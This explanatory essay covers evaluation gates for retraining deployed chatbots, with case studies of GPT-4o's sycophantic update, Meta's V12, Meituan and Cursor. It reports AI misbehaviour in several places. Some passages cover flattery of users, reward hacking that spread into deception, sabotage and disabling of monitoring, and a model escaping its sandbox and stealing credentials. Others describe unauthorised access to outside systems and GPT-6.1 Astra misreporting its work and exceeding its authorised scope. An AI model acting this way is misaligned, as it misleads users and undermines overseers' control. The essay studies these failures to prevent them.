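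The human measurements still hold despite this dispute, because evaluators did misjudge those models' outputs. It is less clear that ordinary RLHF produces such models. For a loop that trains on users' reactions, the reply about the reward model is partly persuasive. People often ask a chatbot about things they can't check, so their thumbs-up may carry little information about whether the answer is true. But a deployed model usually has the document it is answering questions about, and the model in the original study mostly didn't. The case closest to a product is therefore an informed model with an uninformed judge. Chandna and colleagues didn't test that case, because they gave the story to both or withheld most of it from both. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that products trained on user feedback have already shown this behaviour.

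### Whether a learned hack spreads

A developer can patch a broken tool call once someone finds it. Learning one hack would do more damage if it also made the model behave worse elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found some sign of this in their experiments with user feedback. Harmful behaviour learned in one simulated setting carried over to close variants and often to quite different settings. Most other research on the question uses coding tasks in which a program supplies the reward.

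In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in the company's production training environments. They gave a model information about possible hacks, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding tasks where it could cheat. According to Rogero's overview, learning to cheat sharply increased deception, disabling of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chat but not from more complex tasks, so the model could have passed a test made up of ordinary conversations.

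Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the most affected models misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, but most of that average came from a 65% rate on one test, about framing a colleague. Some control models, trained identically but without the loopholes, also drifted slightly. In one setup the largest model misbehaved less after training than before.

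The difference may come from the models, the training methods or the tasks, and Golechha and colleagues don't claim to know which. Changing what a model has read about reward hacking doesn't seem to protect it reliably. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then let them cheat on coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

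Two other studies suggest that what spreads is a tendency to pursue whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 different beliefs about what a grader and other authorities wanted. As o3's reinforcement learning progressed, it sided with the grader more often across 14 coding evaluations. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) took a model the size of Anthropic's large Opus model and trained it on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

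Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for recent incidents of this kind. Their experiment can't establish this, because they chose environments with known flaws that developers would normally try to remove.

None of these coding studies trained on thumbs ratings or satisfaction scores, so they show at most what could happen when a feedback loop rewards a hack often enough. Qi and colleagues' model appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader and no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving, much as the chatbot in the simulated therapy chats behaved well with users who showed no sign of vulnerability. A developer who tests only under those conditions could miss the misbehaviour and release either model.

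## Two updates that scored well and turned out worse: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Meta's V12

OpenAI and Meta have each published an account of a retraining loop that went wrong in a live product. In both cases, some scores rose before release, but the company did not act on a warning from another check. The live A/B test favoured OpenAI's update and went against Meta's, and most of the lessons about evaluation gates come from that difference.

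### How OpenAI changed GPT-4o's training

OpenAI was training GPT-4o on user preferences well before April 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and their choices fed into training. People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily this way were hardly better on internal tests of science and reasoning. The same versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

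In the April update, OpenAI combined the new thumbs-based reward with other changes, including improvements to memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its "early assessment" is that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when they were combined. It believes the combination weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

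An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering response 0.2 below a plain one, and two new signals each score it 0.6 above. If a developer adds only one new signal, at 15% of the weight, the flattering response still scores 0.08 lower overall, and training at β = 0.1 cuts its odds by more than half. Testing each signal alone would therefore show flattery falling both times. If the developer adds both at 15% each, the flattering response scores 0.04 higher overall, and the same training raises its odds by about half.

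*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a more definite cause. It reports that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and found that training had weighted the exchanges users liked too heavily. Neither account describes retraining the model with one change removed, the direct way to separate the effect of the ratings from that of memory or fresher data.

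### What the checks showed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update, and the company narrowed them down to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. It then A/B tested these with some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing the users' favourite from several versions added a round of selection for whatever users liked, on top of the training itself.

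The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, also generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary users could pass them.

Only the hands-on testing gave a warning, and the two accounts differ on how clear it was. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's account, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. If the newspaper's version is right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, rather than the vague one it describes, which would have been harder to weigh against good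 numbers.

OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks", and Willison (2025) took the phrase as more evidence that the whole industry runs on vibes. In this case, though, the impressions from the sessions were more reliable than the metrics.

No release check measured sycophancy. Yet, as Fortune pointed out, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already said that the assistant should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

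OpenAI therefore had to choose between the testers' impressions and the measured results. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. One user pitched a cafe serving soggy cereal as a joke, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company treated this behaviour as a safety concern.

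By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. The change was quick, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that such instructions affect a model's outputs less than further training does. On Monday the company started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rollback was complete for free users and should reach paying users later that day.

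The rollback didn't remove the problem, because the version it restored, known as GG and dating from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, which carries a later Wall Street Journal report, also describes the restored version as sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back any further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

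If GG was the version that HH had to beat, the comparison understated the problem, because it could show how much more flattering HH was than GG but not how far GG had already drifted. Drift can build up unnoticed this way, as in the earlier warmth example.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so these cases are better evidence about the other versions in use that year. OpenAI and others say it isn't settled how far chatbots cause such crises.

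### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, poor reliability and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on proxy measurements or testers' judgments, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a version before release.

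A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". How much that would help depends on how the company measures satisfaction. HH users were more likely to return daily, so a loop that measured long-term satisfaction by return visits would have favoured HH even more.

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, 64% below the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added an evaluation of emotional reliance, one of the topics that had been confined to research in April.

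These results show that OpenAI kept the measurement part of its promise. They are weaker evidence that it would block a launch. The sycophancy section of the GPT-5 card gives no threshold for failing a candidate, and neither document describes OpenAI holding back a version that users liked, the situation the promise was meant to cover.

The GPT-5 measurement has another limitation: OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model was optimised for a proxy of the behaviour being measured. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical commentary on the card, argues that such training teaches a model to flatter people without their noticing, though it accepts that subtler flattery would still be a large improvement in the short term. The A/B results partly answer this criticism, since they show that the improvement extended beyond a fixed set of test prompts. But a grader that misses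 subtle flattery would miss it in live traffic too.

Some outside evidence doesn't depend on OpenAI's grader. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Commercial pressure to use feedback also continued. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message was linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to the Journal article that Low reposted, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and named LM Arena as one place where the company should lead. The company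 told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep feedback from having too much influence and that it balanced feedback with expert review. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, though many of them were distraught at losing it.

### Meta's V12

Meta's failure attracted no public attention, but Nie and colleagues give more numbers for it. V12, the twelfth version of the company's character-chat model, dates from 25 November 2024. Its predecessor, V11, had been a success, raising engagement breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2% in its A/B test. Breadth reflects the share of days on which users engage, and depth reflects how much active users engage.

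The paper doesn't specify how V12's training differed from V11's. It describes the optimisation as aggressive and later cites V12 as a reason not to train directly on predicted user reactions, which suggests that V12's reward included them.

Before a release, Nie and colleagues calculate how often a reward model prefers the candidate's response to the previous version's. V12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on user traffic, the highest rate of any version, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from staff, contractors and other testers. The paper's text presents the two figures as results on two kinds of traffic, while a chart caption describes reward models trained on the two kinds. Either way, the apparent improvement with user traffic did not appear with internal traffic.

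Nie and colleagues also used a second type of reward model, which evaluates both responses together to choose between them, partly to guard against reward hacking. It gave V12 a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic, so it did not flag a problem. Both types were trained on the same collection of preference data, which may be why the second didn't reveal the first one's errors.

In the A/B test, V12 changed breadth by +0.05% (95% confidence interval −0.40% to +0.48%) and depth by −2.9% (−5.6% to −0.2%). The evidence that V12 reduced depth is thin because the interval nearly includes zero, but there is much stronger evidence that it failed to improve engagement. The reward model rated V12 higher 70% of the time, yet V12 had no measurable benefit for the metrics the reward model was supposed to predict.

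Nie and colleagues believe V12 overfitted. In their view, training pushed it towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably, and it adapted to the particular user traffic behind the reward model's training data instead of getting better at conversation in general. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The internal traffic served as a rough holdout set, because what the reward model had learned about the user traffic did not help V12's responses there.

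The paper also reports a sharp rise in emojis in V11 and V12, which the team says it corrected by adjusting its annotation guidelines and data. The published figures don't clearly show either the rise or the correction. The share of responses with an emoji was 15.9% for V11 and 16.7% for V12, compared with 20.2% for V10 and 27.8% for V1, and the paper's table stops at V12. The team may have measured the rise on a different set of responses, but emojis are still uncertain evidence of what went wrong with V12, especially since V11 reportedly had the same problem while engagement rose.

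Nie and colleagues count V12 among the versions they deployed, so the test seems to have changed how they trained the next version more than what happened to V12. V13 followed about six weeks later and raised depth by 19.4%. If that rise was measured against V12, V13's gain over V11 was nearer 16%, because part of the rise only made up for V12's loss.

### The ceiling on win rates

After V12, the team set a rule that a candidate's reward-model win rate should stay below 65%, ideally at 60%. They also began to treat a wide gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning. Readers can check both parts of the rule against the results for all eight versions released after the public launch.

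| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
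| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The 65% ceiling looks too strict by these figures. V11 and V14 both exceeded it on user traffic, and they had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues say that V13 to V15 all kept to the rule, but V14's 68.1% did not. Elsewhere they mention keeping win rates below 70%, a limit that V12 exceeded but V14 did not. With only one failure, we can't tell from the data where between 68% and 71% the danger starts, or whether it starts at a fixed number.

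The gap between the two win rates separates V12 from the rest more clearly, at 27 percentage points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. The internal win rate alone also matched the breadth results. The three versions that won fewer than 51% of internal comparisons, V8, V12 and V15, were the only three of the eight without a statistically significant gain in breadth. A match like this would arise at random 1 time in 56, but it was found after the results were known, so it is much weaker evidence than if it had been predicted.

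The results are also more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. By the central estimates, six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. The summary says seven, but V8's breadth fell slightly. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 had statistically significant gains in both. If each test used the previous version as its baseline and every effect lasted, the eight results would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. Some of that came from new features. Nie and colleagues attribute a 1.7% gain in breadth to image generation, which V9 introduced, and that is roughly all of V9's gain in breadth.

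### Why the live test caught only one of them

A live test can expose a flaw in the reward only if the flaw doesn't also raise the live metric. Suppose the reward is quality + bias and the live metric is quality + s · bias, where s is the share of the reward's bias that the live metric has too. An update that lowers quality by 1 and raises bias by 3 then raises the reward by 2 and changes the live metric by 3s − 1, so the live metric rises whenever s is more than a third. If s is 0.8, it rises by 1.4 and the developer sees a successful test. If s is 0.1, it falls by 0.7.

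At OpenAI, s was probably high, because the A/B test measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. The reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test measured those ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Someone who likes being flattered will tend to approve of a flattering response both in training data and in a test, and may also use the model more.

Meta's reward models scored one response at a time, while the live test measured how much people chatted over a week. A reward model can mistakenly give unusual text a high score, but users have no reason to value that text as highly. V12's gains in reward apparently came from such mistakes, so they disappeared in the live test. If the reward model had instead learned to favour flattery that keeps people chatting, the update would probably have passed the same test.

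The reports describe a clear preference for HH in OpenAI's test, so a larger sample would only have measured that preference more precisely. A longer test could have helped if people tire of flattery, and OpenAI's first statement says the company had not fully accounted for how interactions change over time. Even so, the complaints that led to the rollback came within two days of the full release.

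Those complaints had been hard to see in a small test because they came from a vocal minority, and in words instead of ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 objected publicly, there would be 50,000 complaints, but a test on 100,000 people would produce only ten. The average rating can rise even if those ten people are appalled. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

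The complaints don't prove that most users were worse off with HH, and the later protests over GPT-5's coldness show that some people wanted the warmth. The case against HH rests on its responses, which endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, whether or not the user was pleased. Judging those responses requires a standard other than users' approval, which the hands-on testers supplied.

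### What Meta's engagement test could not show

Meta's test caught V12 because the model failed to raise engagement, so the test could not have caught a model that raised engagement at its users' expense. HH would have looked like a good release by Meta's main measures, since people preferred it and came back to it more often.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. It is unclear whether heavy use caused these outcomes, because people who are already lonely or distressed may use a chatbot more. People may also use Meta's characters differently from ChatGPT. Still, the finding makes it hard to assume that an 18% or 19% rise in depth, as with V11 and V13, means users were better off.

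Engagement is also a poor measure of a model's other abilities. Nie and colleagues compared V7, the last version before the public launch, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model it was built on. V7 scored lower on all eight benchmarks they report. Most of the differences were small, but V7 scored 50.5% against 68.0% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 66.6% against 86.0% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. It also scored lower than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on both. These losses came before the launch, when annotators' preferences were the main reward, so training on the wider public's reactions can't have caused them.

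Comparing each version only with the previous one would have hidden the loss in mathematics. MATH scores rose from 35.4% in V2 to 50.5% in V7 and 58.7% in V14, but V14 was still nine points below the Llama model. Programming scores on MBPP fell after the launch, from 70.0% in V8 to 55.8% in V14, even though V14 had the largest gain in breadth of any version. People who chat with a fictional character may never ask it to write code, so Meta could reasonably accept that loss, but its A/B tests did not show that programming had declined.

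## How an evaluation gate decides whether a candidate is released

OpenAI had many measurements of HH, the update it later withdrew, and a contrary impression from its testers, but it had no settled rule for what to do when the two disagreed. An evaluation gate is a rule of that kind. It takes the candidate and the deployed version and returns the one that users should get:

```
GATE(candidate, deployed)
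  if win_rate(candidate, deployed) <= w:              keep deployed
  for each listed test t:
      if score(deployed, t) - score(candidate, t) > m[t]:   keep deployed
  for each safety check s:
      if candidate does not pass s:                   keep deployed
  run a limited live test
      if it shows harm, or is inconclusive:           keep deployed
  if the human reviewer does not approve:             keep deployed
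  release candidate
```

Here w is the win rate the candidate must exceed, for example 50% or 55%. Each listed test t, such as a set of programming tasks, has its own margin m[t], the largest loss the developer will accept on that test.

The candidate has to meet every condition, so the order of the checks doesn't change the decision, but it does affect the resources used and the risk. The live test comes after the safety checks because it exposes real people to the candidate, and checks that use fewer resources should come before those that use more. At Meituan's food-delivery business, Jiang and colleagues stopped one candidate after a single test case showed that training had left it making endless tool calls. Running the full test would have wasted resources.

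If the evaluation is inconclusive, the deployed version stays in place, so a candidate needs evidence in its favor to be released. How well this default protects users depends on the quality of the deployed version. When OpenAI rolled back version HH, users got the earlier version GG, which was also sycophantic.

Under this rule, the human reviewer can reject a candidate that passed every other check but can't approve one that failed. Under OpenAI's looser process of April 2025, the company could release a candidate because its numbers were favourable, despite a warning.

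### What each check adds

The win rate covers the widest range of prompts, because a judge can compare two responses to almost any prompt. That breadth also means it can hide a loss on one kind of prompt. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for code, and the candidate loses all of those comparisons but wins 56% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 55.4%, which passes a 55% threshold. A test of only programming tasks would reveal the loss.

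Regression tests cover only what somebody thought to list, and a change can damage behavior unrelated to its purpose. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested the effect of adding general rules to a model's prompt. On a task that required answering from supplied documents and citing them, Qwen 2.5, a small open model, passed 26 of 30 cases without the rules and 9 of 30 with the rules added to the user's prompt. Stricter instructions about the output format improved data extraction in both of the models tested. A developer who tested extraction but not citations would have missed the drop. The 30 cases were variations on a few handwritten ones, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to other systems.

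Safety checks test for behaviour that is too rare, or too dependent on circumstances, to show up in ordinary comparisons. Testers create those circumstances on purpose, and in red-teaming they try to make the model misbehave. The live test instead uses whatever real users bring. Commey describes offline and live evaluation as complementary: offline tests catch failures the developer already knows about, while live use reveals new ones and changes in what people ask. Neither will reveal a fault that has no test and that users enjoy. Human reviewers can notice such a fault, but they read few conversations.

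A second check on the same conversations can also reveal a failure that the first one misses. When Meituan tried an alternative training method, the model learned to hand customers over to human staff in the first turn. Inspectors confirmed errors in only 1.88% of its conversations, a lower rate than for any version Meituan put into service, because a conversation that ends immediately leaves few decisions to get wrong. But the model passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, since it hardly ever solved the customer's problem.

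### Why a safety failure should block a release

If a gate averages its results, a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. That is reasonable for two measures of ordinary quality, but not when one of them is safety. Suppose a developer averages a helpfulness score with the percentage of safety tests passed. If a candidate gains 4 points of helpfulness and its safety pass rate drops from 99% to 98%, the average rises by 1.5 points even though the failure rate has doubled. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, a rise in failures from 1% to 2% would mean 100,000 more failures every day. The harm may also fall on a small group, like the vulnerable users in the simulated therapy chats, while everyone else gets the gain in helpfulness.

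Averaging safety and helpfulness scores does more harm over repeated releases, because each release can lose more safety in return for helpfulness. If the original model passes 99% of the safety tests, ten releases that each lose one percentage point of safety and gain two of helpfulness would all get through the gate, and the last would fail 11% of the safety tests. A veto on any candidate that scores below a fixed floor of 98.5% on safety would have stopped the first release.

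Meituan's rules include both a separate limit on violations and an average of scores. Jiang and colleagues say that their model can replace the commercial one only if its rate of hard violations, such as prohibited actions, is no higher, however much quality improves. But they describe this as the long-term objective. They decide whether to promote each new version using the average of two scores, the share of 559 simulated cases passed and the share without a confirmed error.

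An improper refund would normally lower both scores. But a candidate that issued three new improper refunds and fixed seven conversations whose only error was tone would still gain more than it lost. Only the live comparison or the human reviewer could then stop its release.

There is a good reason to use the average, though, because a gate that tolerated no loss on either score would have rejected three of the five retrained versions. One raised the rate of confirmed errors by 0.37 percentage points, and two lowered the share of cases passed, by 0.13 and 1.07 points. On 559 cases, even the largest of these changes amounts to about six conversations. Averaging the measures of ordinary quality and keeping separate vetoes for prohibited actions seems sensible. A developer can't make everything a veto, because each one adds a chance that a noisy test will block a sound candidate.

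### AlphaGo Zero and a target that needs no proxy

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used one of the simplest gates. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how each new version of the neural network played 400 games against the best version so far. If it won more than 55%, it became the new best version and generated the next batch of training games. A network that was only equally strong would pass by luck about once in 50 attempts.

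This gate protected the training data, because a weak network would have filled the next batch with poor games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in 2018 that DeepMind's successor program, AlphaZero, had no such gate. It kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest weights to generate games. AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. The two programs differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the gate, but it shows that the loop could improve the network without one.

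AlphaZero's training loop could correct itself because winning, as determined by the rules of Go, was the reward, the test and the goal. If an update made the network weaker, it lost games, the losses entered the training data, and later updates pushed against the mistake. A bad version also harmed nobody in the meantime. By contrast, a chatbot that starts to flatter its users gets more thumbs-up, and later updates push it further towards flattery.

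Even in Go, though, the win rate in self-play can miss weaknesses, because it only covers opponents that play like the program itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman program that also learned through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged.

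AlphaGo Zero's gate had no upper limit because it measured the real goal, which was winning games. A network that wins 80% of its games against the old one is much stronger. Meta's 65% ceiling applies to a win rate estimated by a reward model, and that estimate is only a proxy for the real goal.

### The gates at Cursor, Meta and Meituan

Cursor's gate is the shortest because it has to fit into a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues run each new version of Composer on automatic test suites, including the company's own CursorBench, check for significant regressions, and deploy it if the results are good. Their A/B tests take too long to run before every release, so they rely on monitoring after deployment to catch slow changes, such as the fall in how often Composer edited code.

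Meta's gate takes more than a week. Before the public launch of Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues relied on annotators who chatted with two versions at once and compared their responses at every turn. The conversation then continued from one of the two responses, picked at random regardless of the annotator's preference, to keep it from moving in a direction that favored either model. Versions V2 to V7 won between 50.2% and 52.5% of these comparisons with their predecessors, so all of them would have fallen short of the 55% threshold used for AlphaGo Zero.

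After the launch, reward-model win rates took over much of this role. Nie and colleagues keep the prompts for these comparisons separate from the training prompts. Meta also runs nine public benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and automatically measures specific habits, such as preaching, repeating stock phrases or refusing harmless requests. Candidates then go into a seven-day A/B test, usually with about 10% of traffic in each arm. A new version can enter production only after passing automated safety evaluation and red-team review.

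Meituan's gate tests candidates on simulated cases based on the company's written policies. Whenever a policy changes, software generates a new set of cases from it, and Jiang and colleagues freeze the set so that every candidate faces the same ones. In one type of case, the order system lists a meal as delivered, but the customer says it never came. A language model plays the customer and has access only to what a real customer would have seen. Another program holds the order data and changes it only when someone performs an action, so an agent can't change the data just by claiming to have issued a refund.

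The participants cannot see the answer key. After the conversation, an assessor uses it to check that the agent took the required steps, did nothing prohibited and left the order in the right state. The run fails if the evidence for any of these is missing. In the missing-meal case, an agent therefore fails if it guesses the order's status without looking it up, even if the guess is polite and correct.

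Inspectors then read the same conversations for errors along the way, including bad language or poor service that did not affect the outcome. The two results form the score

S = ½ · [cases passed (%) + 100 − conversations with a confirmed error (%)].

The candidate must score at least as well as the deployed version. It then serves part of the live traffic alongside that version, and finally a person has to approve it.

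The live comparison seems to have served more to inform than to block releases. Jiang and colleagues give no threshold for it, and each of the first three retrained versions became the starting point for the next, even though their satisfaction ratings were 3 to 8 percentage points below the commercial model's. The first retrained version scored 1.1 points higher offline than its predecessor, but it trailed the commercial model in satisfaction by 8.0 points, compared with 4.6 for its predecessor. Few customers left ratings in those weeks, so the wider gap may be due to chance.

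### Comparing with the last version or a fixed one

All three companies compare candidates with the version in use, which shows whether users would be better off after the switch. This comparison doesn't limit the small losses that can add up over many releases. At its fastest, Cursor could release about 34 versions in a week, so a loss of 0.1 points per version on a test would total about 3.4 points over that week.

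Comparing successive versions with the same fixed model shows the total change in quality across releases. Nie and colleagues compared their pre-launch versions with GPT-4o, and the win rate rose from 37.4% for V3 to 46.2% for V7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rise over four releases would result if each version beat the previous one 52.3% of the time. This fits the range that annotators reported for the individual steps, so here the small gains added up. If the win rate against GPT-4o had stayed flat, the team would have learned that its versions were getting better only at beating each other.

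However, fixed references become less useful as models improve. A version that would win 55% of comparisons with its predecessor might raise the win rate against a much weaker reference only from 95.0% to 95.9%. Reference tests can also go out of date, as they do at Meituan whenever a policy changes. Jiang and colleagues warn against comparing scores from tests built on different policies, so each new test has to be run on both the deployed version and the candidate. They also acknowledge that they don't check whether a candidate can still follow an older policy when given one.

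Meituan's live comparison measures each new version against a commercial model that serves customers in the same weeks, which keeps the reference nearly fixed. A holiday rush or a change in the surrounding software then affects both models. Meituan will lose this reference once it stops using the commercial model, unless it keeps sending that model a small share of the traffic.

A developer can also compare the candidate with two versions. The candidate must beat the deployed version, and it must not lose by more than a set margin to a version from several months earlier. If OpenAI had tested for flattery in April 2025, comparison with an older version could have revealed the drift in GG as well as in HH.

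### Checks that block and checks that inform

A developer also has to decide which results can stop a release. Before the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI let its safety evaluations block a launch but used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. If a test can't block a launch, the decision is up to people who may be eager to release the model.

Some measures are still bad grounds for blocking a release, because they can change for good or bad reasons. Meituan monitors how often its agent passes customers on to human staff, but treats this as secondary because a handover is sometimes the right response. Response length is also ambiguous, since a longer answer may be more thorough or just padded. When such a measure changes sharply, someone should read the conversations to find out why.

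A gate could respond to Meta's warning about diverging win rates by holding the candidate until somebody has explained the gap. This is stricter than merely noting the divergence but less strict than blocking the release. A hold would have suited the testers' unease about HH. Their impression may have been too vague to justify abandoning the update, but it was a good enough reason to spend a few days building a test for flattery.

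### Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

If a gate wrongly passes a candidate, releasing it in stages can limit the damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Unlike in an A/B test, the first users in a staged rollout need not be a random sample, so organisations with early access, for example, would be unlikely to discover that a model gives bad advice to someone in a personal crisis.

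Each stage of a rollout has to last longer than problems take to surface. OpenAI concluded that something was wrong with its GPT-4o update about two days after releasing it to everyone. If it had held the update at 5% of users until then, it would have exposed about 25 million of its 500 million weekly users, probably still enough for it to notice complaints from a vocal minority.

Monitoring continues after the last stage. OpenAI runs automatic checks for misaligned behaviour on all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and says this takes significant computing power. Before that release, it also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Such a simulation poses no risk to users, but the tasks came from OpenAI's staff and may not resemble what customers do.

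An alert doesn't help much if nobody acts on it quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later.

Developers can shorten this delay with a rollback trigger, which means deciding in advance what will make them restore the previous version. They choose a measure, a level, a period of time and a person with the authority to act. At Cursor, a steep fall in the rate of edits could be a trigger. The reward shouldn't push the chosen measure upwards. An update that earned more thumbs-up ratings would never have triggered a rollback that depended on those ratings falling.

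Restoring the old version can take time. OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap before it rolled back HH. Commey's results suggest that such a patch needs regression tests as much as a new model does. The developer also has to deal with the data from the withdrawn version. If users' reactions to HH stayed in the training logs, the next reward model would learn from their approval of its flattery.

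### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the preceding model, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had been authorised to do without checking with the user.

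The same model was better at finishing hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before the work is complete. The improvement and the fault may well be connected, because a model that has learned to push past obstacles will also push past some that people put there on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the right balance is difficult to find. If OpenAI had averaged the scores for task completion and staying in scope, the candidate could have passed.

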